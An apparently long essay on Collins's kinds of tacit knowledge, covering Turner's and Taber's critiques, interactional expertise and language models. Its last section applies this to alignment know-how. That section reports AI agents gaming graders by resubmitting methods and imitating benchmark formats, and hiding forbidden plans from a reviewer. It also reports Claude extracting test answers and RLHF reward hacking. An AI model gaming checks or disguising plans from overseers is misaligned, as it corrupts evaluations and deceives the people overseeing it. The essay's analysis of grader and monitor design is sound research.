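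If everyone's habits are different, the most likely explanation of why traffic flows is that people correct each other until their habits fit together. Three cyclists in one town might always let buses pull out, each for a different reason. Ana does it because a bus once nearly knocked her off. Ben believes the law requires it. Chloe copies whoever is in front of her. A newcomer who doesn't let buses out will hear horns and have some narrow escapes until he forms a habit of his own. An observer would say the town has a custom of giving way to buses, but the cyclists need not have anything in common except what they do when a bus pulls out. The "custom" would be the observer's summary of their behaviour. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner), Turner still objects to treating practices as entities that exist and that one could have a theory about.

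This account explains the first three steps of Collins's argument well and leaves out only the fourth, which was the doubtful one. No single cyclist decides what is acceptable, the town's behaviour drifts as cyclists adjust their habits to one another, and anyone who stops riding stops being corrected.

Collins's *Refining the Tacit* (2013) replies to the journal issue that contained Turner's article. It opens by describing Wittgenstein's later philosophy as a "dominant role model" from the start of Collins's career in sociology. One can use that philosophy to answer Turner by asking what it means to correct someone. Some drivers honk because a cyclist has done something wrong, and others because they are in a bad mood. A cyclist who learned equally from both would ride badly, so she has to tell fair complaints from unfair ones. But whether a complaint is fair depends on how people there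 generally ride and drive. Turner's mechanism therefore seems to need the common standard it was supposed to replace.

Turner could say that she needs only one more habit, ignoring complaints that other people don't back up. This seems an adequate account of how she learns. It explains less well what makes the bad-tempered driver wrong, because "few people would have sounded their horns" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "he had no business sounding his". Collins has the stronger argument about standards, but it doesn't show that the cyclists have the same thing in their heads.

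### An observation that could separate them

Ordinary traffic can't settle whether members of a community share any tacit knowledge, because both accounts predict that experienced cyclists will ride together smoothly. A situation new to everyone would be more informative. Researchers could film junctions in two cities, stop each film just before somebody has to give way, and ask experienced cyclists from both cities, separately, who should go first. Some films would show everyday situations and others something none of the cyclists had met, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

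On either account, cyclists from the same city should agree in everyday situations, since they have been correcting each other for years. The accounts differ about the new situations. If the cyclists share an understanding of how to ride in their city, they should still agree with each other more than with the other city's cyclists. If they have only separate habits that happen to fit together, their answers should scatter. For example, suppose a private coach, which Ben thinks the law on buses does not cover, is about to pull out. Ana will wait because it is large, Ben will ride on, and Chloe will look for someone to copy.

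Widely scattered answers would be strong evidence against shared understanding. Agreement would be weaker evidence for it, because people with similar brains and experience may extend different habits to a new case in much the same way. Collins could also say that if the answers scatter, the community has not yet settled the new case, so there is nothing for its members to know. Both he and Turner would then expect the members to settle it after riding together for a while.

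The experiment would thus test whether members of a community have something in common, but not whether the community itself knows anything. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle whether it does, because in both accounts the same people ride in the same way and newcomers learn by joining them. People who train newcomers can ignore that question, but Turner's point about sameness matters to them. If he is right, a manual based on interviews with one experienced member will describe that person's habits, not the community's. It would be safer to interview several members separately and look for cases where they disagree.

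### Whether "located in society" is mysterious

Collins says that collective knowledge is located in society, which sounds as though society itself can think. The sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote of a collective consciousness that was more than the thoughts of individuals, and many later sociologists have been wary of the idea. Turner reports that Collins offers an account for "the ontologically bashful", presumably people who would rather not believe in such things. Yet in *New Scientist* Collins called collective knowledge the "one real mystery left" in the subject, partly because we do not know in detail how we acquire it.

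Collins defends his view by comparing the social to Newton's gravity. Something we cannot explain, he argues, isn't nonsense "so long as it has consequences". But physicists accepted Newton's gravity largely because he had a law for the force between two bodies (*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²), which astronomers used to predict the return of a comet decades in advance. Collins has no such law. He can predict that somebody cut off from a community will fall behind its customs, but Turner can predict the same from habits. The comparison shows that we may use the social to explain things before anyone has explained it, but it gives us no reason to place knowledge in society instead of in people.

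Taber objects to that placement, starting with Collins's metaphor of the individual as a parasite who feeds on the collectivity's knowledge. A parasite is separate from its host and gives nothing back, but a society consists of its members, and the knowledge some of them take must have come from others. Taber suggests comparing people to the cells of a body instead, with newcomers mostly taking and experienced members mostly giving. His comparison seems right, and Collins could accept it without changing the rest of his account.

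Taber's criticism of the neural net is more serious. Collins argues that the gaps between brains don't matter because the gaps between neurons are also huge on the scale of an atom. Taber replies that the gap between two neurons should be compared with the length of a neuron, and by that measure it is tiny. He also thinks distance is irrelevant, because neurons and people affect each other differently. One neuron affects the next by releasing a chemical, which the second neuron doesn't have to interpret. People have to turn their thoughts into speech or gestures, which someone else must notice and then interpret using a slightly different version of the language. The connection between people is also intermittent and often noisy. Collins can't easily dismiss this, because his own account of strings depends on the difference between passing on a pattern mechanically and interpreting it.

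Taber concludes that knowledge exists only in individual minds, even when people pool what they know or inspire each other to think of something new. He grants that human knowledge could not develop without society.

He may well be right about where the knowledge is stored, but there is still a collective kind. A banknote in a drawer stops being money when the country withdraws it, although nothing in the drawer has changed. Similarly, the returning traveller's slang stayed in her brain but became wrong because other people changed how they spoke. We can say that individuals store the knowledge, while the community's practice determines whether it is still correct. This account involves nothing mysterious and is enough for sorting know-how, though Collins would probably think it concedes too much to the individual.

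Collins decided that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge, so he does not need to treat a visit to another laboratory as evidence of collective knowledge. Taber also takes the craft knowledge that passes between laboratories to be one of Collins's main examples of the collective kind, and objects that scientists could pick up such skills by watching and copying one another, without a group that knows things. They could, but the case for collective tacit knowledge does not need this example.

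### Two errors in sorting

Knowledge is collective when a community's practice determines who is right, however many people have it. Nearly everyone can walk, and nobody can list the muscle contractions involved, but one person's walking would be no different if everyone else stopped. Specialists can also share a skill, as palaeontologists do when they learn to spot fossils on a beach, but it is still somatic as long as the object determines who is right. If every palaeontologist took a certain pebble for a fossil, it would still be a pebble. A language with only two remaining speakers is collective, because each of them can still be wrong by the standard of how the two of them talk.

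People also mistake knowledge divided among specialists for collective tacit knowledge. No single engineer could build an airliner, but for each part somebody knows how to make it, and in many cases could write it down. The knowledge is spread across the group, much as two officials may each hold one of the keys needed to launch a missile, which is Taber's example of the trivial sense in which a group can have what no member has. Collective knowledge in Collins's sense, by contrast, is knowledge that every competent member uses.

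The other mistake is to call knowledge collective because nobody has yet tried to write it down. Visitors must have thought only a native could absorb the Pittsburgh Left, until someone named and explained it. Communities have many customs like this. A new employee may take months to pick up an office's dozen customs about who copies whom into an email, though a colleague could have listed ten of them in an afternoon.

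To avoid this mistake, somebody has to seriously try to write the knowledge down. Asking members what they do is not enough. Taber recalls a warning by the psychologist Guy Claxton about research on children's ideas of science. A child asked why water evaporates may work out an answer on the spot, and the researcher then presents as a theory what had been only a feeling about how things go. An experienced driver asked why she waved someone through may also state a rule she has never followed. It is better to give the written account to a newcomer and watch what happens. If she does well, the knowledge was relational. If she goes wrong, members can add what was missing and let her try again. The knowledge is probably collective if she always needs more corrections, if what she needs to be told differs from town to town, and if advice that worked last year now gets her into trouble.

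## Whether collective knowledge can be learned from talk or text alone

A newcomer who makes mistakes when following even the best written guide may do well after a year of conversation with the people who wrote it, even if she never does their work. If she can learn from talk what she could not learn from the guide, she might also learn it from a recording of the talk or from a large enough library. If a machine could learn a community's knowledge by reading, Collins would lose much of his reason for ranking collective knowledge as the hardest kind to make explicit.

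### Learning to talk like a physicist

Collins thinks a person can learn collective knowledge from talk alone, a view he reached through an argument about computers. Dreyfus held that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. The AI researcher Doug Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialize them.

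His solution was to separate the group from the individual, as *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) explains. A community whose members could not bend their knees would have no chairs to talk about, but one person who cannot sit can learn about chairs from people who can. So a group needs both practices and language, while a single member can come to understand the practices through the language alone.

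In the late 1990s Collins was spending much of his time with physicists who hoped to detect gravitational waves. He noticed that he could join in their technical conversations, although he could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a specialty's spoken language, gained through long conversation with its practitioners without doing the work.

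Learning collective knowledge from talk takes more than repeating what the practitioners say. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already got the noise low enough, so the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Someone who had only followed the explanation would probably have given up there. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the configuration that the large machines would use to get more light. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring noise of its own, though he thought such noise boring rather than fundamental.

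Collins and Evans also conjecture, more boldly, that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They admit that this may be wrong and is hard to test. A person who fails may not have talked to practitioners for long enough, and a person who passes may have learned something by handling the equipment. Their former student Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical involvement tended to understand a field better. Collins answered that such people also hear more of the talk. His reply is fair, but it shows how easily the conjecture can be defended against unfavourable evidence.

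### The imitation games

Alan Turing based his test for machines on a parlour game in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden man and woman, who may pretend to be each other. Collins and his colleagues use a similar game to test for interactional expertise. A judge from some group questions a real member and a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins explains that blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while few sighted people hear much of the talk of blind people.

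*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two games that Collins played himself. In the first, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one. Seven said they could not tell which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

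The rules helped him by excluding mathematics, since a request for a calculation would have exposed him at once. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his PhD, and the organizers edited out obvious signs of style. The game tested only whether he could make sound technical judgements in words, and seven questions are a small sample of such judgements.

By 2015 Collins was going to only about one of the field's meetings a year and suspected that his expertise had faded, so he answered eight new questions, including one about how a tenfold increase in laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work answered them too. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each 1 to 4 points, so each person could score at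 most 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew the work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the other physicists. The most successful of the other physicists said he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for committees, and popular articles. That sort of learning had barely raised his group above the social scientists, which suggests that conversation teaches something reading does not. But Collins had also spent far more time on the subject, so the amount he heard may matter more than the fact that he learned through conversation.

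Collins marked the physicists down partly because his own knowledge was out of date. One question asked which sources of noise a detector avoids by going underground. He was thinking of the wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he thought the physicists had the answer wrong. Ten years earlier, physicists in the field would have agreed with him, but they had since found this effect to be small and were more worried about tiny ripples in the ground.

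Collins calls this an iconic example of how interactional expertise decays. But it is a poor example of collective knowledge, because the wind had the same effect on the mirrors whatever physicists believed. He also says a short conversation would have brought him up to date, so the knowledge he lacked was relational. Much of what the games tested was probably relational too, since questions with right answers tend to be about things somebody can state.

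He felt more strongly the loss of his ability to tell how seriously to take a physicist's message, now that he did not know who was writing or why. In the first two days after the detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails, which came from 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and a few years earlier he would have known around 40. Exchanging facts would not quickly restore his ability to judge such messages, and neither game tested it.

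### Why reading the internet might not be enough

Collins learned physicists' talk by joining in, whereas language models learn mostly from other people's writing. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) denies that learning from the internet is socialization, though he grants that language models come closer to human learning than earlier programs did, because they absorb language as people use it and could in principle keep up as it changes.

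Collins divides human socialization into three stages. A child first learns at home to speak and to tell right from wrong. School then teaches her to write and gives her some early technical ideas, and a university or an apprenticeship later teaches her the language of a specialty. A language model starts most of the way through the second stage. In his view, it has missed the small, trusting group that keeps out most of the world's opinions. Parents consistently call a rattle a rattle, and he speculates that this gives a child her first idea of truth. Small groups of research scientists also agree on what they are looking at and are careful about whom they admit, whereas on the internet people with outlying views are often the most active.

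To show that his argument does not depend on consciousness, Collins imagines a newborn baby who can read and is given the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks she would not form a stable world either. Developers try to make up for this lack afterwards, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he compares them to surrogate parents who put in a moral compass by hand.

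The thought experiment about the baby cannot show what a reader of everything could work out. People who disagree strongly about vaccines still agree about what to call a rattle, and a reader could notice which words people use consistently. Collins says that learning from the internet works brilliantly for fluent English, because nearly everyone who writes there is fluent. Language is also his main example of collective knowledge. If he is right about fluency, machines have already learned a good deal of collective knowledge from text, and the remaining question is how much more they can learn.

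*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a blog post that treats language models as a cultural technology, also argues that culture always passes from mind to mind through some external medium, in families as well as libraries. A child never has direct access to what her parents know, only to the sounds and gestures they make, which are strings in Collins's vocabulary. Collins concedes that machines able to handle speech and recognize objects might one day acquire the equivalent of a childhood. So he and his critics disagree more about which strings a learner needs, and in what order, than about whether strings are enough.

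### A paper that physicists ignored

The best case for learning from speech comes from what experts choose not to read. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who argued that standard detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One of the physicists called the paper professionally done, but they recognized it as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

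*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists eight reasons for this choice. Collins's own is that training directs physicists' attention towards some things and away from others. The physicists gave the rest. Something about the style was wrong. They had never heard of the journal, the author, or any similar article by him, and he had achieved little in science. The journal and the paper drew on a narrow circle of authors who cited one another. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had long ago lost interest in those.

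The judgement is tacit even though most of these reasons are easy to state. A program could look up an author's record or count his citations. But "I have never heard of him" is a good reason only from someone who would have heard of him if he mattered, and physicists reach that position by talking to one another for years. The reasons also need weighing. Collins and Thorne remark that a rule against citing one's own circle might count against their own article, which cites Collins a great deal. Physicists will also briefly consider even a wild idea if its author has earned their respect.

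Physicists share the judgement mostly in speech because they seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a colleague. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose credibility had by then collapsed, published a paper claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. In 2015 the paper passed the automatic screening of the server where physicists post preprints. The screening program was far cruder than a language model, so its failure is weak evidence of what a modern system could infer from the fact that almost nobody had cited Weber.

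Collins and Thorne did not test a language model on the fringe paper. They accept that a model might happen to find similar criteria in the written record, but they think physicists would distrust a statistical measure of importance because it would also exclude anything radically new.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. Experts marked its answers near zero out of ten. Without the papers, the same model scored between about 6 and 10. Because of that instruction, the result does not show whether a model could recognize fringe work by itself.

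They also asked a panel of models to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of a thousand solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that no neutron star can be that heavy, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair. A physicist in the field would have seen both problems. But the researchers had asked for an article, not an opinion on the claim, and a model trained to follow instructions may simply write the article.

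### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's own experiment used a puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to B, because the chance that the car is behind A is still 1/3, which leaves a 2/3 chance that it is behind B.

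In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, though the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think the likely reason is that people had discussed glass doors on the internet or developers had put in the correction by hand, not that the models had become better at reasoning. Yet when Collins kept the doors opaque and had the goats defecate on their way in, ChatGPT handled that perfectly too. This is hard to explain by the model having read about glass doors, and Collins and Thorne admit that it remains a puzzle.

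In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne tried a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A survivor who wants a goat should stay with door A, which has a 2/3 probability of hiding one. All 20 models on the panel advised switching, and none of their answers included the possibility that the survivor might want the goat. Collins and Thorne also tried the new version on ten people, after explaining the original puzzle to them. All ten raised that possibility, though several were confused about the odds.

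The panel included six OpenAI models (ChatGPT-4o, 4o mini, 4 Legacy, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) and four from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and Deep Research). The others were Grok 3 with and without DeepSearch, DeepSeek, DeepSeek R1, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Mistral, Cohere and Meta's assistant. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and Collins and Thorne report no test of newer ones, so the result describes models as they were in the spring of 2025.

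Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne discarded two who gave no explanation and two who got stuck disputing the original solution, so the comparison was not quite even. Even with those four counted, ten out of fourteen is very different from none out of twenty. But many of the models came from the same few companies and had probably learned from much the same text, so they did not provide twenty independent results.

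The meaning of the difference is less clear. Novels and films often show that food matters more than cars after a disaster, so this is hardly unwritten knowledge. Collins and Thorne do not report asking the models directly whether a survivor would prefer the goat. A correct answer would have shown that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it.

Collins and Thorne call this kind of failure "overshadowing". It happens when so much text supports one answer that a model gives it even when the question has changed. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, as if he had asked about Schrödinger's cat, which starts the experiment alive. Collins and Thorne accept that the apocalypse result could be described in the same way. If so, the models relied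 too heavily on a familiar text, and the result does not show that they lacked something people learn only from one another.

They also expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because people will have written about it. Evidence against their view would therefore have to come from a model solving a new puzzle that nobody had discussed, not from a newer model solving this one.

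### Another sense of "tacit"

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge. Budding takes the term from Martin Davies, who used it in 1990 for something between a rule that a system stores explicitly and a rule that its behaviour merely happens to fit.

Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, a single internal mechanism must produce, for example, the answer "Paris" however the system is asked where the Eiffel Tower is. A system that had memorized each question separately would have many such mechanisms. Third, those questions must share some internal feature that sends them to the single mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition, because a word such as "coffee" produces a slightly different pattern of activity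 in each context. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, and that language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers.

Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered the place in a model where one fact seemed to be stored. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it also said that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. A single change affected many answers, as one would expect if they had a common cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves aside whether models have knowledge in any stronger sense.

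She and Collins can both be right, because they mean different things by "tacit". Davies's conditions concern how a system produces its answers, while Collins asks whether anybody could make the knowledge explicit and whose practice makes an answer correct. The location of the Eiffel Tower is printed in guidebooks, so for Collins it is explicit knowledge, even if a model holds it tacitly in Davies's sense. A model could also predict perfectly which papers physicists will ignore and still fail Davies's conditions, if it used many unconnected shortcuts to do so.

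### Recording the talk

A more direct challenge to Collins is that people can record speech. Physicists already discuss much of their work by email, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of speech among people who know each other. A developer could train a model on those emails and on recordings of meetings and lunches. Collins and Thorne accept that this might work. They can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to pick up their understanding as Collins did. Like him, it would lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also warn that feeding a model speech from everywhere would be dangerous without the boundaries that scientists maintain around their groups.

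Recording would also be a practical problem, since people speak less frankly about their colleagues when a microphone is on. The model would need fresh recordings too, or it would fall behind as Collins did. But if it kept making the physicists' judgements correctly, their collective knowledge would have become explicit by mechanization, even if nobody had managed to write it down as criteria. Turner, who thinks that members of a group have only individual habits that fit together, would presumably say that the model had acquired one more such habit.

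Success in mathematics does not settle whether language models can learn collective knowledge from text alone. A model that proves a previously unproved theorem casts doubt on Collins and Thorne's sweeping claim that models fail as soon as a question is new. But people can check a proof step by step, as can a computer if the proof is in a suitable formal language, and its correctness does not depend on what mathematicians think of its author. Collins and Thorne expect machines to do well in "hypernormal" sciences, where researchers agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. A better test in mathematics would be whether a model can tell which theorems mathematicians will find worth proving.

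The physicists' choice of what to read would be a good subject for an experiment. Researchers could collect papers that appeared after a model's training ended, including fringe papers in a professional style and strange ones by respected physicists. Twenty specialists would say privately which papers they would follow up, before anyone had discussed the papers in print. Three versions of the same model would then predict their answers. The first would be trained only on published text. The second would also be trained on the group's recorded conversations and emails. The third would get an equal amount of extra published physics instead, to check whether any improvement came simply from more material.

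The researchers would compare how often each version agreed with a specialist and how often two specialists agreed with each other. If the version trained only on published text did as well as the specialists, reading would be enough, and Collins and Thorne would be wrong about speech, at least in this field. If only the version with the recordings did as well, talk would contain something missing from published text, but a machine could learn it without anyone accepting it as a colleague. If all three did much worse than the specialists, Collins's claim would stand for now. Repeating the test two years later without further training would show whether the successful versions had begun to fall behind the field, as Collins did.

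## Sorting alignment know-how: training, testing and reading models

Many of alignment researchers' skills are narrower than deciding which papers deserve attention, such as choosing settings for a training run, writing tests, and reading a model's output. The questions given earlier apply to each skill separately, in the same order: could someone state it now, do only human limits stop a learner from using a description of it, and does a community determine what is right? None of the researchers discussed below sorted their know-how in Collins's terms, so the sorting here is an interpretation of their work.

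### Small choices in training code

In 2020 OpenAI published an influential way of using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. A model first learns to imitate summaries that people have written. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to earn higher scores from a reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned by imitation:

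*R* = *r* − *β* × *D*

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *D* measures the drift, and *β* sets how much the drift costs.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt this method from scratch, with access to OpenAI's code, its data and one of its trained models. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, lists 25 details for anyone who wants to repeat it. The table gives six of them.

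| Detail | Where it came from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use different markers for the end of a summary and for blank padding | Their own advice, against common practice | With one marker for both, training ignores the ending, and the model often writes on without stopping |
| Switch off dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training | Earlier papers | With dropout on, the same text gets a different probability each time, so the drift penalty becomes unreliable |
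| Set the right spread for the reward model's starting weights | OpenAI's code | Determines how large the first scores are |
| Reshuffle the posts and use them again when they run out | A guess, because the paper reported a million training episodes but there were only 116,722 posts | The model sees each post between eight and nine times |
| Give an unfinished summary a score of −1 | A guess, because OpenAI's model always finished in time | Every summary gets a meaningful score, and the model learns to stop |
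| Rescale the rewards within each batch | Earlier code | Summaries get shorter and a judge likes them less, though not when it compares summaries of similar length |

Readers can easily misunderstand even an exact formula, such as the one for a model's starting weights. OpenAI's code sets the weights' standard deviation, or typical size, to 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the width of the model. The 2020 paper gives 1/(*d* + 1). Huang and colleagues call this a minor typo, but it may be the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which mathematicians often use to describe random spread. In that case, the paper and the code agree. But a programmer who took the printed figure for the standard deviation would start a model of width 2,048 with weights about 45 times too small.

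All these details are relational knowledge. Most look like mismatched saliences, since a team that reshuffles its posts whenever they run out is unlikely to think this worth reporting. The list is also logistically demanding, because a single task involves dozens of details, though each takes only a sentence to explain. Huang and colleagues explain what should go wrong without each detail, but of the six in the table, the last is the only one for which they report training models both with and without it. Some of the others may be habits rather than knowledge, copied from working code as laser builders copied the short top lead, and may make little difference.

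Huang and colleagues got further with written sources than the builders of the TEA laser had, and their two larger models outperformed the one OpenAI had released. This is probably because code contains much more detail than a journal article. A program will not run if a setting is missing, so readers can find every setting in the code, even if nothing there indicates which ones matter.

Open work of this kind has since become easier to repeat, but it is far from standardized. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that the popular open-source tools still vary widely in such details. For example, training usually involves an extra network that predicts the eventual reward. Some people start this network from an earlier version of the model and others from random weights. Two groups that report using the same algorithm may therefore have run different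 procedures, and a reader needs their code to find out which ones they ran.

By 2026 researchers had begun to use language models to catch omissions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent ways of training bad behaviour out of other models. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected it if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run, such as a setting or how the agent had made its data. This works well against mismatched saliences, because the checker does not share the writer's sense of what is too obvious to mention. It works less well against unrecognized knowledge, because the checker still has to judge which lines of code are important and could overlook one that everybody thinks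 trivial.

### Recipes that companies keep back

Checking cannot supply what a company has decided not to publish. Anthropic's summary of the study is a small example. In one experiment a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, devised data for training an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had just over 2,000 examples, which the company says is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If efficiency here means the number of examples, the production procedure used more than 30 million. The summary doesn't describe the production examples, their source or their order in training. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment either, because Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models.

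This is concealed knowledge. An employee could copy the files for a new colleague in an afternoon, and a rival would need permission more than a long apprenticeship. Companies probably conceal it because a good recipe would save competitors money, and a collection of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden) would help attackers as well as defenders.

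A rival who obtained the recipe might still miss what makes it work, just as the Glasgow physicists could have read about pork fat in a book without learning that the experiment depended on the grease. The rival could not tell from the thirty million examples alone which thousand of them matter, and the company's own staff may not know either.

Secrecy also makes the rest of a laboratory's know-how hard for outsiders to sort. If competitors fail to match a model, the reason might be a missing file, a skill that takes practice, or a way of working that people can learn only by joining the company. Outsiders should therefore be slow to conclude that a successful laboratory has a culture that nobody could write down.

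### Graders that a model cannot fool

The people who run a test keep its questions hidden as part of good method, because a model that has trained on them can pass without having improved. This is one of many precautions in designing a grader, which is the set of rules, program or other model that gives a model its score.

A model under training tends to find any way of scoring well that its grader allows. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with their smallest model, the total reward went up while the summaries became terrible, with whole sentences run together without spaces. The drift in these runs was about 50 and 85. With *β* at 0.05, a drift of 85 lowers the total reward by only 4.25 points, and the reward model evidently scored the strange summaries high enough to outweigh this penalty. Another model, GPT-3.5, preferred these summaries to ones written by people less than 20 per cent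 of the time.

Sometimes adding one sentence closes a loophole. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used a model to rate tutors' replies to children's mistakes in mathematics. They started with an earlier definition of a useful reply, noticed that it did not explicitly penalize tutors for simply giving the answer, and added a sentence saying that useful replies help children correct themselves.

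Chen and colleagues needed stronger precautions because their agents were trying to raise a score for up to two days. An agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. For each benchmark (a standard set of test cases), a separate program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new model had closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

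A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half of the gap to 1. The program then took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so that an agent could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. Another model checked the agent's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

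The agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts that a monitoring model checked afterwards. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only the resubmissions worked. If chance alone moves scores by a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten identical entries will score about three points too high on average.

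Once someone has noticed a trick of this kind, the knowledge of how to prevent it is relational, because it can be stated as a short rule such as "Score each method only once." Experienced designers probably know dozens of these rules and would have trouble listing them all, but could recall the right one when they saw a particular grader, which is typical of logistically demanding knowledge. A loophole that nobody has found is not yet anyone's knowledge. Anthropic reports that it recently learned of Claude extracting test answers from a remote server and picking out its best results, and a designer who had interviewed every expert before then might not have heard of it.

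Two parts of the skill may not be relational. One is the unease a designer may feel about a grader before she can say what is wrong with it. That feeling should not be classified until someone has checked whether it predicts anything. If it does, the test in the next part applies.

The other part is deciding what counts as cheating, which looks collective. An agent that resubmits the same method is trying to benefit from luck. But Chen and colleagues also report the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, and they note that picking the highest of many noisy scores biases it upwards. Few researchers would call that cheating, as long as whoever does it discloses it and tests the winning method again on something new. The line between honest selection and cheating depends on what the research community accepts, which changes over time. Psychologists, for example, became much stricter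 during the 2010s. A rule can settle the cases people have anticipated, but a designer facing a new one has to know how her colleagues would judge it.

### Seeing that something is wrong

An experienced researcher may glance at a training run's graph or a page of a model's output and see that something is wrong before she can say what. Her ability resembles a chess grandmaster's ability to spot a strong move. It can still count as somatic knowledge, though it involves no manual skill, because Collins treats the brain as part of the body.

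Only the part of her know-how that she couldn't state can be somatic. Anybody can spot summaries without spaces after hearing about them once, and a short program can do it by measuring average word length. An unusually large drift is just as easy to describe. Many of the warning signs that newcomers learn from colleagues are probably of this relational kind.

If she still notices faults that colleagues with her full list of signs miss or notice much later, the remaining skill is a good candidate for somatic knowledge, because whether she is right does not depend on other researchers' opinions. A broken model would still be broken even if everyone in the field admired the training run that produced it. Likewise, whether an agent secretly used forbidden data depends on what it did, which its logs may record.

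The test is whether a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, can match the expert. Researchers would collect the early stages of many training runs and label each by how the run turned out. They would train the classifier on some of these, then test it and several experts on the rest, giving the experts a few seconds for each. If the classifier did as well as the experts, only the limits of human brains would stop a newcomer from using what it had learned. The labels have to come from outcomes because a classifier trained on the expert's own verdicts would learn her opinions, including the ones she shares with her colleagues for no good reason.

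Faults are usually rare, so simple accuracy is misleading. In Chen and colleagues' study, a program that labelled every attempt honest would have been right 97.6 per cent of the time. A better measure is how many faults the expert and the classifier each catch when both raise the same number of false alarms. Even a good detector will raise many false alarms. One that caught nine in ten of the 39 cheats and wrongly flagged one in twenty of the honest attempts would flag about 113 attempts in total, of which only 35 would be cheats.

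Experts also disagree with one another, so nobody should expect a classifier to agree with them perfectly. Cho and colleagues show how to allow for this, although whether a reply to a child is caring depends partly on custom. They asked eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics to rate 40 replies, with six people rating each reply. The model's ratings correlated at 0.71 with the tutors' average. The reliability of an average of six tutors was only about 0.8, which implies that the agreement between any two of them was about 0.4, so the model probably came as close to the group as a typical tutor would have.

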